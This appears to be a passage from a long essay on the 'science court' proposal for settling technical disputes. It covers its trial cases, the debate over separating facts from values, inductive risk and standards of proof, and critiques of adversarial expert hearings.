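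Casper and Wellstone wanted a much broader adversary forum for disputes over technology. Kantrowitz replied that such a forum was possible, as long as a science court dealt only with the scientific facts and kept out of values and "competing life styles". This is a reasonable answer, because whether Minnesota needed the power line depended partly on how fast demand for electricity would grow and how much power the existing lines could carry, and experts can be cross-examined on both. A hearing on those questions would have been far more relevant to the farmers than one on health alone, though it would have left open why they should be the ones to give up their land.

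In *Science Court Proposal in Retrospect*, Banks (1980) concluded from the Minnesota case that a science court could help when scientists disagree among themselves about a narrow regulatory question, but that it stops being an effective way to resolve a conflict once the public has joined in. Supporters of the science court partly agreed, since they blamed the failure on how far the dispute had gone before anyone proposed a hearing. One failed negotiation is thin evidence for a general rule. If the rule holds, though, a science court would not have been effective for the disputes that led its founders to propose it, because those disputes, above all the one over nuclear power, were already public and bitter.

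The dispute lasted years longer than the proposal. A study for the Minnesota Legislature described the farmers' opposition as increasingly militant and predicted no quick resolution. Tripp (1980) was still an active protester when writing *Farmers Topple Towers*, and the movement's newsletter, *Hold That Line*, appeared until June 1983.

### The two cases that Kantrowitz counted as successes

Many people took Minnesota as proof that a science court could not work. Kantrowitz objected that the governor had only proposed one there and nobody had tried it. He named two other cases where he thought the idea had succeeded.

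One proposed science court concerned routine X-ray screening for breast cancer in women under 50. The editor-in-chief of the *Journal of the National Cancer Institute*, who thought doctors needed guidelines, proposed it in early 1977. No hearing took place, but the editor later reported that "the very possibility of a science-court procedure" had been enough to make the medical societies concerned agree on guidelines.

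Kantrowitz was inconsistent in discounting Minnesota because nobody held a hearing while counting the X-ray guidelines in favour of the science court's findings, since nobody held a hearing there either. At most, the guidelines show that professional bodies will sometimes settle a disagreement to avoid having it examined in public. That would be useful, but the only evidence for it is the word of Kantrowitz, who proposed the science court. The societies may have been close to agreement already. People who settle under pressure may also agree on a compromise that none of them thinks the evidence supports.

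The other case did involve a hearing. In the spring of 1977, the predecessor of the Department of Energy had to compare eleven alternatives to the two leading designs for a fusion reactor, a machine that would produce energy by joining light atomic nuclei in an extremely hot gas. The agency wanted to know which of the eleven deserved faster research. Officials chose an adversary procedure because they believed ordinary peer review would take too long.

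For each design, the agency appointed advocates, who had usually helped to develop it, and critics, whose job was "to ferret out crucial physics and technology questions". A panel then gave the design separate numerical scores for its physics, the chance that engineers could develop the technology, and how desirable the finished reactor would be. The panel consisted of plasma physicists, experts on reactor systems and a representative of the electricity industry.

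James Decker, who chaired the committee that organised the evaluation, was generally pleased. He liked the scores because they forced the panel to make difficult judgements, but he warned that the detailed criticism of each design mattered more than its total score. Some critics had not understood their role or taken it seriously. On the whole, though, the participants "behaved much more like scientists than lawyers", and critics sometimes came to agree with an advocate who produced convincing evidence.

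Of the early cases, this one came closest to a completed science court, since two sides argued and other people judged. But it differed from the task force's plan in ways that made it easier. The critics were assigned their role and had no cause or livelihood to defend against the design, which makes it much less painful to change one's mind. The panel members came from the field under dispute, whereas the task force had wanted judges from neighbouring fields. They also scored how desirable each reactor would be, which judges in a science court are not allowed to do. The agency wanted the result for its own funding decisions, so nobody had to persuade an angry public to accept it.

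Kantrowitz thought power made the difference. He told Physics Today that the energy agency could simply announce that it would use the procedure, while the governor of Minnesota could not compel anyone.

### The exchange over power-line fields

While the negotiations in Minnesota dragged on, Mazur was refereeing his exchange of claims at Syracuse, on a similar dispute in New York. He wanted to find out whether a referee could manage such an exchange. Opponents in a heated dispute usually dislike each other, and a referee cannot punish those who refuse to cooperate. Each side might word its claims so that nobody could refute them, and the procedure might collapse before it reached a judge.

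He described the problem and the trial in *Separating Disputes over Facts from Disputes over Values* (1979), written with Marino and Becker. Part of the problem, as Weinberg had pointed out, is that no experiment can prove a complete absence of harm. If someone claims that five gallons of apple juice a year are harmful, judges can never reject the claim outright, and readers of their report might start to worry about apple juice for no reason. Real claims can be hard to disprove even when they contain numbers. An opponent of the supersonic airliner wanted a science court to examine whether its exhaust would reduce stratospheric ozone by "up to 20 percent", a claim that even a tiny reduction would make correct.

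Mazur wrote to Becker and Marino, who thought the lines hazardous, and to four experts who had argued that they were not. He introduced himself as a nonpartisan and enclosed an article about the science court. Some of the experts needed reminders, but most replied. Only Becker and Marino drew up a list of claims, and the others confined themselves to criticising it. The list had three steps:

1. Electric and magnetic fields of the kind that power lines produce can cause biological effects in people.
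2. The fields around high-voltage lines are likely to do so.
3. Nobody can show that any such effect is harmless.

No opponent could refute any of these claims. Refuting the first would require proof that no biological effect of any kind is possible. The second does not define how probable "likely" is. The third uses the absence of proof as an argument for one side.

Becker and Marino wrote the first claim on their list to refute one of the four experts, because they believed he thought weak fields could not have biological effects. He told Mazur that he had never held that view. The two sides had been opponents since 1974 and had testified in the same regulatory hearings, but in three years they had hardly spoken to each other.

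The revised list was much better. Becker and Marino now claimed that people exposed for as little as five years to the field of a particular type of 765-kilovolt line would differ from similar unexposed people in growth, biological stress, nerve and heart function, and psychological behaviour. They listed measures for each area, such as height, blood pressure and reaction time, so a researcher could test the claim by comparing the two groups.

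Three of the four experts responded. Two thought the claims were specific enough to judge, and disagreed with them. The third still found them almost impossible to judge, and asked for the strength of the field, the length of exposure and a complete list of what would be measured. Without that list, he said, Becker and Marino could answer any negative result by proposing something else to measure.

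His request mattered even more than he suggested, because the revised claims mention 18 measures. If the fields had no effect and a researcher tested each measure separately at the 5 per cent significance level, the chance of finding at least one "significant" difference would be 1 − 0.95¹⁸, or about 60 per cent, assuming that the measures are independent. A referee would therefore have to get the two sides to agree on how many differences, and which ones, would count as support for the claim, but Mazur stopped before that point.

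He then asked the experts to debate the revised claims, but those who defended the power lines refused. One called the adversary approach "anti-science", and another objected to Marino himself and called his arguments "sophistic". Others openly gave tactical reasons, saying that a public hearing might give Marino credibility he did not deserve, or that an untried procedure might "go wrong" and contradict the National Academy of Sciences, with consequences for the country's power supply.

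Some of these reasons are fair. An expert who thinks a claim is baseless can reasonably worry that a formal hearing will make it look as credible as the opposing view, even if the judges reject it. But the same experts had already appeared against Becker and Marino at public hearings on the lines, so the claims had received plenty of attention. A science court would have added direct questions from an opponent and a published finding.

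The exchange is good evidence that a referee can get better wording from hostile experts, because anyone can compare the two lists. The evidence is limited, though, because Mazur wrote the article with the two scientists on one side of the dispute and none of the four on the other. He says he acted independently of his co-authors during the exercise.

### The hearings at Berkeley, Dartmouth and Washington

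Kantrowitz later ran a few hearings himself, at the University of California, Berkeley, and at Dartmouth College. One subject was Love Canal, a working-class community fighting the chemical industry over leaked waste. The experts argued about whether the leaked chemicals had made nearby residents ill, not about who should pay or whether families should move.

The hearings were informal. According to Mazur, the participants behaved as they would in a university seminar, except that the rules kept policy out of the discussion. Students, professors and members of the public attended, and most seemed to find the hearings instructive.

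The best-documented hearing took place at Dartmouth on 24 May 1985, on President Reagan's plan to shoot down Soviet missiles, which its critics called Star Wars. Mandel (1986) reported on it in *Star Wars*, an article for the college's alumni magazine. Edward Gerry, who had served on a study team that advised the President on missile defence, spoke for the programme. Richard Garwin, a physicist and critic of the programme, spoke against it. They spent the morning working out which statements they agreed on, and were to argue about the rest in an open session that afternoon.

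By lunchtime Gerry and Garwin had agreed on so much that there was "almost nothing to talk about", said Kantrowitz, who was "absolutely flabbergasted" and a little embarrassed. They had accepted fifteen statements. They agreed that a defence could not work if it let an enemy place mines in space within lethal range of its satellites. They also agreed that countermeasures, the steps an enemy might take to defeat the system, were a fundamental problem for an effective defence, and that the programme was exploring possible solutions to every countermeasure anyone had raised in public.

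The statements were real progress for a dispute in which both sides were running television advertisements with children's drawings in them. An adviser to the President had acknowledged in writing that countermeasures were a fundamental problem. But the statements did not settle whether that problem could be solved, which was the question that divided the country. Critics said that countermeasures would always be quicker and cheaper than the defence. Both men could accept that the programme was "exploring possible solutions" because the phrase committed neither of them to a view on whether the solutions would work. Mandel thought the statements were hardly breakthroughs but were at least a start.

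Kantrowitz wanted experts to answer for their claims in public, but Gerry and Garwin had done most of their useful work before the open session began. The audience got the list of points they agreed on without seeing how either man had arrived at it. This may be an acceptable tradeoff, as people often find it easier to concede points in private.

Greg Fossedal, a journalist who campaigned for missile defence, told Mandel that experts mostly agreed on what was plausible and disagreed about whether a partly effective defence was worth building, so the argument was not really scientific. Jay Lawrence, a Dartmouth physicist on the other side, thought the technical and political questions were tied together. In his view, a realistic picture of what the system could do would immediately raise the question of whether it would make the country safer or speed up the arms race. If either was right,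 that helps explain why the two experts ran out of facts to dispute.

In 1991 the University of Washington used a science court in a review of bovine growth hormones, which farmers give to dairy cows to increase milk production. Jurs mentions it in a footnote citing a Seattle Times article but does not describe how the university ran the court or what it found.

### Mazur's four lessons

In 1993 Mazur drew four lessons from these trials. They are the nearest thing to results that the science court has produced, but there were only a handful of trials, and supporters of the idea ran most of them. Nobody gave the same dispute to an ordinary committee for comparison, and most of the trials Mazur relied on ended without judges ruling on anything.

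Mazur's most confident claim was that the organisers had never had serious trouble separating questions of fact from questions of policy, and he was puzzled that critics still said it could not be done. The power-line exchange supports him, because comparing people who live near the lines with people who do not doesn't require a view on whether to build them. But in these trials the organiser chose the question and the experts came to answer it. The Minnesota farmers could have accepted that "Do these fields harm health?" was a factual question and still objected that it was the wrong one. Mazur showed that a referee can isolate a factual question, but not that the people affected by a decision will care about the answer.

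Mazur also found that the experts disagreed less than they or anyone else had thought, because each side had typically misunderstood the other. He considered the lists of agreed and disputed statements the most useful product of the trials. The Dartmouth hearing is the clearest example. The power-line exchange is a weaker example than he suggests, because two of the experts flatly disagreed with the revised claims once they could understand them. That exchange cleared up one misunderstanding and made the real disagreement easier to see. It is also hard to judge the value of the fifteen agreed statements without knowing how many the same two men would have agreed on in an informal conversation.

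In every case, the claims that experts still disputed at the end were impossible to settle, usually because nobody had suitable data, so Mazur concluded that a science court did not need judges. Weinberg's arithmetic makes this finding about the claims plausible, since a dispute that existing data could settle is less likely to last long enough to attract a science court. But the finding was mostly the organisers' impression. Mazur assumed that judges would have agreed, but no panel of neutral scientists checked whether one side's evidence on the remaining claims was weaker. The fusion panel shows that judges can do more than declare a question open, because its members assessed unbuilt reactors on incomplete evidence and still said which designs they had more confidence in.

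Finally, Mazur observed that in every case he knew of, the side losing the policy fight was eager to take part in a hearing, while the winning side had to be prodded. He thought this was because a hearing could not improve the winners' position and might damage it. He compared them to the owner of a doubtful patent, who would rather face an inexperienced judge than an expert arbitrator who would see how weak the patent was. The comparison is a little unfair, because a side with a strong case may also refuse a hearing if winning would bring no benefit and preparing would take months. A refusal alone is therefore little indication of how good a side's evidence is.

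This lesson has the best support of the four, because it concerns what people did, and the experts who defended the power lines put their reasons in writing. But Minnesota doesn't quite fit it. The utilities already had their route and were winning the policy fight, yet they were willing to accept a hearing on health and safety. The farmers, who were losing, held out for a different hearing. Each side seems to have asked whether the proposed questions would help it. If the farmers' strongest complaint was about land, the utilities had little to fear from a debate about electric fields, and a finding for the utilities might have made the protest look unreasonable.

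A referee therefore has to negotiate the scope of the hearing before anyone starts wording the claims, and either side can prevent the hearing by refusing to take part. The fusion scientists had more reason to take part, because the agency that organised their hearing was also going to decide which designs to support. An advocate who stayed away would have left criticism of his reactor unanswered.

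## Can the facts be separated from the values?

The power-line exchange left Mazur with a list of claims that researchers could test without taking a view on whether to build the lines. Critics of the science court still doubted that anyone could separate facts from values in a real dispute. Some objected that choosing the questions is already a political act. Others pointed out that judges must decide how much evidence to require before they can uphold a claim, or that scientists who estimate cancer risk fill gaps in their evidence with policy assumptions. Answering one of these objections may not answer the others.

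Mazur thought the critics had set too high a standard. In the article he wrote with Marino and Becker, he argued that statements of fact need only be free of blatant value judgements. They can include values that all the contending groups share, or values too subtle to affect a practical decision. For example, anyone who counts the cancers from a nuclear plant assumes that cancer is bad, but the plant's owners and its opponents agree about that.

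In his 1995 essay, Kantrowitz defended separating facts from values by citing David Hume and Karl Popper, who both held that nobody can derive what we ought to do from facts alone. This is a good reason to stop judges from recommending policy, but it does not address the critics' worry that values had already influenced the statements of fact.

### Choosing the questions

Barry Casper made the objection about choosing questions in 1976, and the sociologist Dorothy Nelkin made it in 1977. Vice President Gore's plan for reforming the federal government later dismissed the science court on similar grounds, calling the process of defining the problem "often subjective and frequently laden with political considerations". Kantrowitz quoted this passage and replied that Gore did not doubt that facts could be separated from values, but did not want to separate them. Kantrowitz conceded that the decision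 to separate them is itself a value judgement, but he thought people could do it better if they tried. That may be true, but it does not explain how to choose the questions.

The philosopher Richard Rudner reported a better reply in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). Many scientists and philosophers agreed that choosing a problem involves a value judgement, but held that the choice comes before the scientific work and is not part of it. A doctor may study malaria instead of baldness because she thinks malaria matters more, but whether her drug works does not depend on that judgement. Rudner believed that values enter science, but he thought the argument from the choice of problems was too weak to show it.

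Separating facts from values fails when whoever asks the question also restricts the possible answers. The philosopher Kristin Shrader-Frechette gives an example in *Evaluating the Expertise of Experts* (1995). In 1992 the Department of Energy was assessing Yucca Mountain, in Nevada, as a place to bury highly radioactive waste. It told its scientists to find the site either suitable or unsuitable, and to call it suitable if they could not prove otherwise. They were not allowed to conclude that they didn't know enough to decide, even though the peer reviewers unanimously warned that predictions about future earthquakes and volcanoes would involve large uncertainties that standard statistics could not measure. The conclusion would have been biased even if every measurement had been accurate, because any gap in the evidence counted in favour of the site.

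A science court has some protection against this. An opponent of the site could have put the reviewers' warning before the judges, who are free to report that the evidence does not settle the question. But this protection covers only questions within the agreed scope of the hearing, which the farmers in Minnesota wanted to widen. Shrader-Frechette notes that experts often define a risk as the expected number of deaths or injuries, while the people who live with it may also care whether they consented to it and whether others bear a fair share. Judges could find out who lives near the site and whether anyone asked for their consent, but they could not determine from evidence how much that should count.

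The objection therefore still applies to the choice of which questions a hearing considers, but it does not show that the judges' findings will be wrong. The organisers can reduce the problem by inviting questions from people outside the two main camps and publishing the questions they reject, with reasons. They will still have to reject some questions, and that is a political decision even if a scientist makes it.

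### How much evidence is enough

Rudner made another argument that he considered much stronger. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so scientists have to decide when it is strong enough to accept one. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We would want to be very sure that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of some poison, but we would accept weaker evidence that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Rudner also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had wanted to be, before setting off the first atomic bomb, that it would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction. Philosophers now call the danger of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk".

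A simple calculation shows how the costs of a mistake determine the evidence needed. Suppose officials must decide whether to restrict a chemical, and the probability that it is hazardous is *p*. A needless restriction costs *A* and a missed hazard costs *B*, each measured against the cost of the right decision:

| | The chemical is hazardous (probability *p*) | The chemical is harmless (probability 1 − *p*) |
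|---|---|---|
| Officials restrict it | 0 | *A* |
| Officials permit it | *B* | 0 |

The expected cost of restricting the chemical is (1 − *p*)*A*, because officials pay *A* only if it turns out to be harmless. The expected cost of permitting it is *pB*. Restricting it is the cheaper choice when *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*A*, which we can rearrange as

*p* > *A*/(*A* + *B*).

An official who thinks a missed hazard is nine times as bad as a needless restriction should restrict a chemical whenever the probability that it is hazardous is above 0.1. A colleague who thinks the reverse should restrict it only when the probability is above 0.9. If the probability is 0.3, she should restrict the chemical and he should permit it, even though they agree about the evidence. Because only the ratio of the two harms matters, they don't need to put a price on a case of cancer, but they do have to say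 how many needless restrictions they would accept to avoid one missed hazard.

How probable a harm must be before officials act also depends on the action they are considering. Ashford (1988), in *Science and Values in the Regulatory Process*, counts warning people about a risk as part of regulation, along with controlling the hazard and compensating the victims. A needless warning label usually costs far less than a needless ban. If the label would prevent much of the harm, officials could reasonably require it when the probability of harm is too low to justify a ban.

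When judges rule that a claim is proved or not proved, they use a threshold, even if they never mention one. If they uphold any claim of a hazard that is more likely than not to be true, they treat a needless restriction and a missed hazard as equally bad. If they require a probability of 0.95, they treat a needless restriction as nineteen times as bad as a missed hazard. The task force left the standard of proof open, so its judges could have made this choice without telling anyone.

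Scientists often use statistical significance as their standard, which involves a similar choice. In one of Mazur's examples, a study finds more colon cancers among people exposed to radiation, with a p-value of 0.06. This means if radiation had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least this large 6 per cent of the time. (It does not mean the radiation has a 6 per cent probability of being harmless.) Because the usual limit is 5 per cent, the researchers would report no significant difference, even though their result is some reason to suspect the radiation.

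A stricter significance level reduces false alarms but makes it easier to miss a real effect. Suppose a chemical doubles the rate of tumours in rats, from 10 to 20 per cent, and a laboratory compares 50 exposed rats with 50 unexposed ones. If it tests for an increase at the 5 per cent level, it will miss the effect about 60 per cent of the time. At the 20 per cent level, it will miss the effect only about 30 per cent of the time, but it will raise a false alarm over one harmless chemical in five. Using more rats would reduce both kinds of error but cost more. In *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values*, Hicks, Magnus and Wright (2019) defend the argument from inductive risk against Brian MacGillivray, who rejects it for risk assessment. They accept that he defeats some versions of it, but maintain that scientific inquiry involves trade-offs that no formal method can resolve.

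In *Managing Values in Science* (2024), the philosopher Eric Winsberg argues that researchers make a value judgement of their own even when they only follow a convention. Scientists abandon their conventions when the stakes are high enough, he says, so a scientist who follows one has in effect judged that the stakes are not that high.

The philosopher Heather Douglas extended Rudner's argument to the earlier stages of research. In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), she used studies of dioxin, a toxic pollutant, to argue that the consequences of error matter when scientists choose a method and describe their data, as well as when they interpret the results. For example, a pathologist may have to decide whether a doubtful growth in a rat's liver is a tumour. Counting every doubtful growth may make a harmless chemical look dangerous, while counting none may mean missing a real hazard.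 Her view of which mistake is worse can affect the tumour count before any judge sees it.

In a later paper, *The Role of Values in Expert Reasoning*, Douglas argued that values may influence how much evidence an expert requires but may never count as evidence themselves. She borrowed an example from the philosopher John Heil, in which a driver checks the oil more carefully before a long journey than before a trip across town because a breakdown would be worse. His wish to arrive, however, is no evidence that the engine is sound. Douglas also suggested a test for bias. An expert who is merely cautious will change her mind when enough new evidence comes in, while a biased one won't. Case managers could apply this test by asking an opposing expert what result would change her mind.

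### Reporting probabilities instead of verdicts

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey thought scientists should not set the threshold for accepting a hypothesis. In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956), he proposed that they report how probable a hypothesis is and leave others to decide whether to act on it. His example was a batch of polio vaccine that might contain live virus. A doctor wants it for children and a vet wants it for pet monkeys, so a mistake would be much worse in the doctor's case.

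Suppose the probability of live virus is 0.05. If the doctor thinks injecting contaminated vaccine is 99 times as bad as throwing away good vaccine, her threshold for discarding a batch is 0.01, and she should throw this one away. If the vet thinks it is only four times as bad, his threshold is 0.2, and he should use the batch. If a scientist reports the probability, both can make the right decision, but if the scientist simply declares the batch safe or unsafe, one of them will be misled.

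Rudner had anticipated this proposal. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.05 has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 0.05, and must therefore have judged the evidence for that number strong enough. Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept any hypotheses, including those about probabilities. But he counted Rudner's objection among the most serious difficulties with his own proposal, and admitted that these difficulties might be fatal.

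Jeffrey's answer may work for a scientist thinking in private, who can keep changing her estimate, but the judges in a science court have to publish a judgment. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Katie Steele accepts that critics were right to attack Rudner's argument as he stated it. But she defends his conclusion for scientists who advise governments, partly by distinguishing private from public decisions.

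Rudner was right that the judges must still decide what number to publish, but this distorts officials' decisions much less than a verdict would. Suppose the judges would have settled on 0.25, but publish 0.3 because they are afraid of missing a hazard. The change affects only officials whose thresholds lie between 0.25 and 0.3, so the two officials with thresholds of 0.1 and 0.9 would do the same in either case. A verdict would impose the judges' threshold on both. The judges could do even better by publishing a range, because officials whose thresholds fall inside it would then know that the evidence does not settle their decision.

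Sometimes the judges may have no good way to assign a probability to a claim. Jeffrey acknowledged that many statisticians of his day thought there were often no reasonable grounds for assigning probabilities to hypotheses, and he knew of no fully satisfactory theory for doing so. In such cases, the judges should describe the evidence and explain why they cannot give a probability, since an invented number would give a false impression of precision.

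Winsberg doubts that experts can give the public a complete list of the values behind their advice, or that the public can give experts a list to work from. Suppose you want to cross the road, see a truck coming, and ask an expert on trucks whether you have time. The expert's answer depends on when he expects the truck to arrive and on how much worse he thinks it would be for you to be hit than to wait. He may not know how much each of these influenced his answer.

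Values also affect how scientists build their models, as Winsberg shows with a study of minimum alcohol prices in South Africa. The researchers estimated that a minimum price of ten rand per standard drink would prevent 20,585 deaths over twenty years. They divided drinkers into five groups by wealth. Using ten groups would have shown the effect on the poorest tenth separately. A researcher who cares mainly about saving lives might find the extra detail a distraction, while one who worries about making the poorest people poorer might insist on it. A reader who sees only the estimate of deaths prevented would not know about this choice.

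Winsberg thinks the public would gain little from learning which methods the experts chose. If the truck expert tells you which brand of speed detector he used, you probably won't know whether it was the cautious choice. But an opponent with the same expertise would know, and could ask what another detector shows. In a hearing on the South African study, a case manager concerned about poverty could ask the researchers to rerun the model with ten groups. The science court's procedure is useful because it gives the job of noticing such choices to someone with the expertise to do it and a reason to look.

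The opposing case manager is unlikely to challenge a value that both sides share. Mazur thought such values were harmless, but people outside the hearing may not share them. Winsberg mentions that scientists may prefer one model over another because of the values of well-paid professionals. If both case managers are well-paid professionals, they may not notice that these values influenced the choice of model.

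### Filling the gaps in cancer research

Carl Cranor, a philosopher at the University of California, Riverside, applied these worries to the science court in *Science Courts, Evidentiary Procedures and Mixed Science-Policy Decisions* (1993). He concentrated on substances that might cause cancer. Scientists assessing them have to decide, for example, how to weigh studies that found an effect against studies that did not, and what to conclude when the people studied were exposed by a different route from the people now at risk. Cranor argued that the data do not settle such matters, so scientists rely on policy judgements. Without these, they would have little of use to tell officials. Scientists on opposite sides might agree only on how many tumours the test rats had, and they might dispute even that number.

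One assumption can change the answer. The saccharin estimate depended on whether harm was assumed to be proportional to the dose or a safe dose was assumed to exist. Douglas explains that scientists cannot easily choose between these assumptions because there are biological reasons for both. The body can defend itself against small amounts of many poisons, but in a large population some people's defences will be weak on any given day. Neither assumption is clearly simpler or explains more. Assuming proportional harm generally protects public health better, while assuming a safe dose makes needless regulation less likely.

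Scientists can also change an assessment by giving some studies more weight than others. Mayo (1988) describes how the Environmental Protection Agency handled formaldehyde after the Reagan administration took office in 1981. The new administrator was due to sign a recommendation on the chemical, but new staff reassessed the data instead. They erased the highest estimates of the risk, gave less weight to studies that had found cancer in rats, and gave more weight to studies of people that had not. Nobody could defend the erasures as caution about the evidence. The change in weight is harder to judge, because a scientist might sincerely think that studies of people are a better guide. An opponent at a public hearing could have read out the missing estimates and made the staff explain the weights.

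A disputed assumption is best stated as part of the claim, as in the saccharin case. But an assessment can involve many assumptions. Shrader-Frechette notes that a 1983 National Research Council report, known as the Redbook, listed five pages of points at which scientists must choose how to bridge a gap in the evidence. Even ten such choices, with two options each, would produce 1,024 possible estimates. Cranor was right to warn that a report without any policy judgements could be almost unintelligible to non-experts.

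Each case manager could name the assumptions that their side considers most reasonable, and the judges could publish only the estimates that follow from these two sets. The judges could then change one assumption at a time to find which one accounts for most of the difference between the estimates. Officials and the public would have two estimates to compare and a short list of assumptions to argue about. Shrader-Frechette suggests that agencies and the public choose standard assumptions in advance, for use when evidence is missing. The judges could add a third estimate based on those.

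Cranor also worried about the words "not enough evidence". Scientists are especially careful to avoid false positives, since a false discovery can waste years of other people's research. Some would not call a substance a human carcinogen without good studies of people, studies of several animal species and several positive short-term tests. Very few substances have all of that evidence. California's legally required list of known human carcinogens had only about 30 substances at the time, and Cranor thought that even some of these might not qualify. A science court that adopted this standard could correctly report that nobody had shown a chemical to cause cancer in people, and many readers would conclude that the chemical was safe. The report would also favour the manufacturers, because many laws leave a chemical on sale until an agency shows that it is harmful.

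Cranor pointed out that courts of law change the standard of proof to suit their purpose. A defendant who pleads insanity may have to prove it in one jurisdiction, while in another the prosecution has to prove that he was sane, so the same evidence can lead to different verdicts. Cranor concluded that people should debate the evidence, the standard of proof and the policy together, with experts on each defending their positions in public.

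Cranor's criticism is strong against a court that answers "Does this chemical cause cancer in people?" with a yes or a no. It is weaker against the task force's procedure, in which the case managers would replace that question with more precise claims. Debating the facts and the policy together does not solve the problem either, because a participant who dislikes a policy can then dispute the tumour counts without admitting why. Cranor allowed that cancer might be a special case, but he thought his argument would apply elsewhere if the facts were very uncertain and mixed up with policy, mistakes had different consequences than in ordinary research, scientific caution favoured one side, and delay mattered. Many of the disputes that a government might send to a science court are like this, since it has little reason to hold a hearing on facts that are already clear.

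### How the judges should write their report

The objections about evidence and assumptions are good reasons not to let a science court issue simple verdicts, but they do not make such a court impossible. The judges should say how likely a claim is to be true and what assumptions that judgment depends on. To meet the objection about choosing questions, the court's report should list the questions that people asked it to consider and explain why the organisers left some out.

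Suppose the judges have heard a case about a chemical and are tempted to write, "There is insufficient evidence that this chemical causes cancer in people." They could write this instead:

> Rats given high doses of the chemical develop more tumours than other rats. Two studies of factory workers found no increase in cancer, but they were too small to detect a rise of less than 50 per cent. We put the probability that the chemical causes cancer in people at between 0.2 and 0.4. If it does, and the harm is proportional to the dose, ordinary exposure adds two cases in 10,000 people. If there is a safe dose, ordinary exposure may add none. The residents' group also asked us to consider whether a substitute is available, but the organisers left that question out of this hearing.

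An official can use this without adopting the judges' values. If she thinks a missed hazard is more than four times as bad as a needless restriction, the formula implies that she should restrict the chemical at any probability in the judges' range. If she thinks it is less than one and a half times as bad, she should permit the chemical. Between those ratios, the decision depends on where in the range the true probability lies, and she may want more research before deciding. She will also need to consider how many people are exposed to the chemical, because two cases in 10,000 may be a small harm or a large one depending on that number.

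The official would also find it harder to pass off a choice of values as a dispute about science. Douglas describes how the George W. Bush administration argued that predictions of climate change were too uncertain to justify mandatory cuts in emissions. She thought the real disagreement was about how to weigh economic harm soon against environmental harm later, but for twenty years the public debate had been about whether the science was certain. If an official is given a probability and still says the evidence is too weak to act on, her critics can ask how bad she thinks each mistake would be.

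## Does arguing both sides help, and who should judge?

Judges can write a report like this only if they have heard and understood the relevant evidence. Kantrowitz relied on opposing experts to supply the evidence and on scientists from neighbouring fields to assess it. Critics in the late 1970s attacked both choices. Researchers have since run experiments on whether hearing two sides helps a judge. None tested the task force's full procedure, but several tested something like part of it.

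### The case against a contest

According to Jurs, Dorothy Nelkin and the judge Howard Markey argued that an adversary hearing would encourage participants to put winning ahead of the truth, and would be very expensive. A scientist is supposed to publish any flaw she finds in her own experiment, but a case manager who finds a flaw in his side's best study benefits if nobody asks about it.

In 1978 the law professor Abraham Sofaer called adversary procedure "peculiarly ill-suited" to finding the truth, because it puts due process and neutrality ahead of whether a claim is valid. In 1981 Albert Matheny and Bruce Williams argued similarly that the science court's supporters had confused a fair hearing with an accurate one. Suppose twelve good studies find a chemical harmless and one poor study finds that it causes cancer. A fair hearing gives each case manager an hour and the same right to ask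 questions, so a reporter in the audience may come away thinking that the evidence is evenly balanced. The judges can still recognize that the evidence is twelve studies to one and say so in their report. The objection is therefore stronger against a televised debate than against a hearing that ends in a written finding, though many people will see only the debate.

Sheila Jasanoff, a professor of science policy and law at Cornell, made the most detailed case for a different procedure in *Procedural Choices in Regulatory Science* (1993). She contrasts scientists who advise regulators with university researchers in an established field, who mostly agree on methods and can leave a question open for as long as they like. The advisers have a legal deadline, often rely on unpublished studies, and come from disciplines with different standards. Molecular biologists, toxicologists and epidemiologists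 may honestly disagree about what counts as an adequately controlled experiment, so an opponent can find something to attack in almost any study. If both sides do this thoroughly, the official is left with two discredited cases and no agreed reading of the data.

A contest between two sides also has no obvious place for a third opinion. If experts from the three disciplines in Jasanoff's example interpret the evidence in three different ways, someone has to merge two of the interpretations or leave one out. The organisers could appoint a third case manager, but each additional manager makes cross-examination slower and harder to follow.

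Jasanoff thinks experts are more likely to agree on how to interpret evidence by negotiating, and supports this with four American cases. In one, the Food and Drug Administration asked an outside panel about sulfites, which keep food from discolouring but had caused severe allergic reactions and several deaths. The panel first favoured warning labels, but after a public meeting with consumer groups, the food industry and researchers, it decided that labels would not protect sensitive people everywhere and recommended banning sulfites on some foods, such as fresh produce in salad bars. The agency accepted the advice and met no serious opposition.

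The Environmental Protection Agency did much worse with Alar, a chemical that regulates plant growth. Its staff concluded that Alar posed a significant risk of cancer. A panel of outside scientists, acting more like judges, found flaws in all the animal studies the staff had used, so the agency asked the manufacturer for new ones. These apparently confirmed the earlier findings. Environmentalists already suspected the panel of siding with industry. The public believed an environmental group's alarming estimate, which rested partly on studies the panel had discredited, and the manufacturer withdrew the product.

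These cases show that regulators have less trouble when they talk to outside scientists early, but the cases are weak evidence about whether the resulting decisions are accurate. Jasanoff judges the sulfite panel a success because nobody fought the decision, but people can also accept a mistaken estimate without a fight. In a third case, about the limit for ozone in the air, a committee dropped its objections after the agency began discussing drafts with it, though Jasanoff acknowledges that the agency had also improved its methods in the meantime. In her remaining case, a court-like panel on the sweetener aspartame was good at identifying where the scientists disagreed, but regulators overrode its advice.

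Negotiation can also hide doubts that officials need to know about. In *What Happens When the Scientists Disagree?*, the political scientist Zeynep Pamuk, who wants to revive the science court in a new form, gives an example from 1976, the year the task force was at work. That January, swine flu killed a soldier at Fort Dix, New Jersey. The federal disease control agency at first recommended making a vaccine but not giving it to anyone. Its director came to favour immunising the whole country, and telephoned the members of his advisory committee to make sure they would not object. Forty million Americans had the vaccine by the end of the year, at a cost of $135 million. The pandemic never came, and researchers linked the vaccine to a higher risk of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis. A later inquiry concluded that the committee had suppressed dissent for the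 sake of consensus. An opposing expert with the right to ask questions in public would at least have made the doubts harder to miss.

### Thibaut and Walker's theory

The psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker thought the choice of procedure should depend on the kind of dispute. They published *A Theory of Procedure* in 1978 with the science court debate in mind, and Sevier's *A [Relational] Theory of Procedure* (2020) sets out their reasoning.

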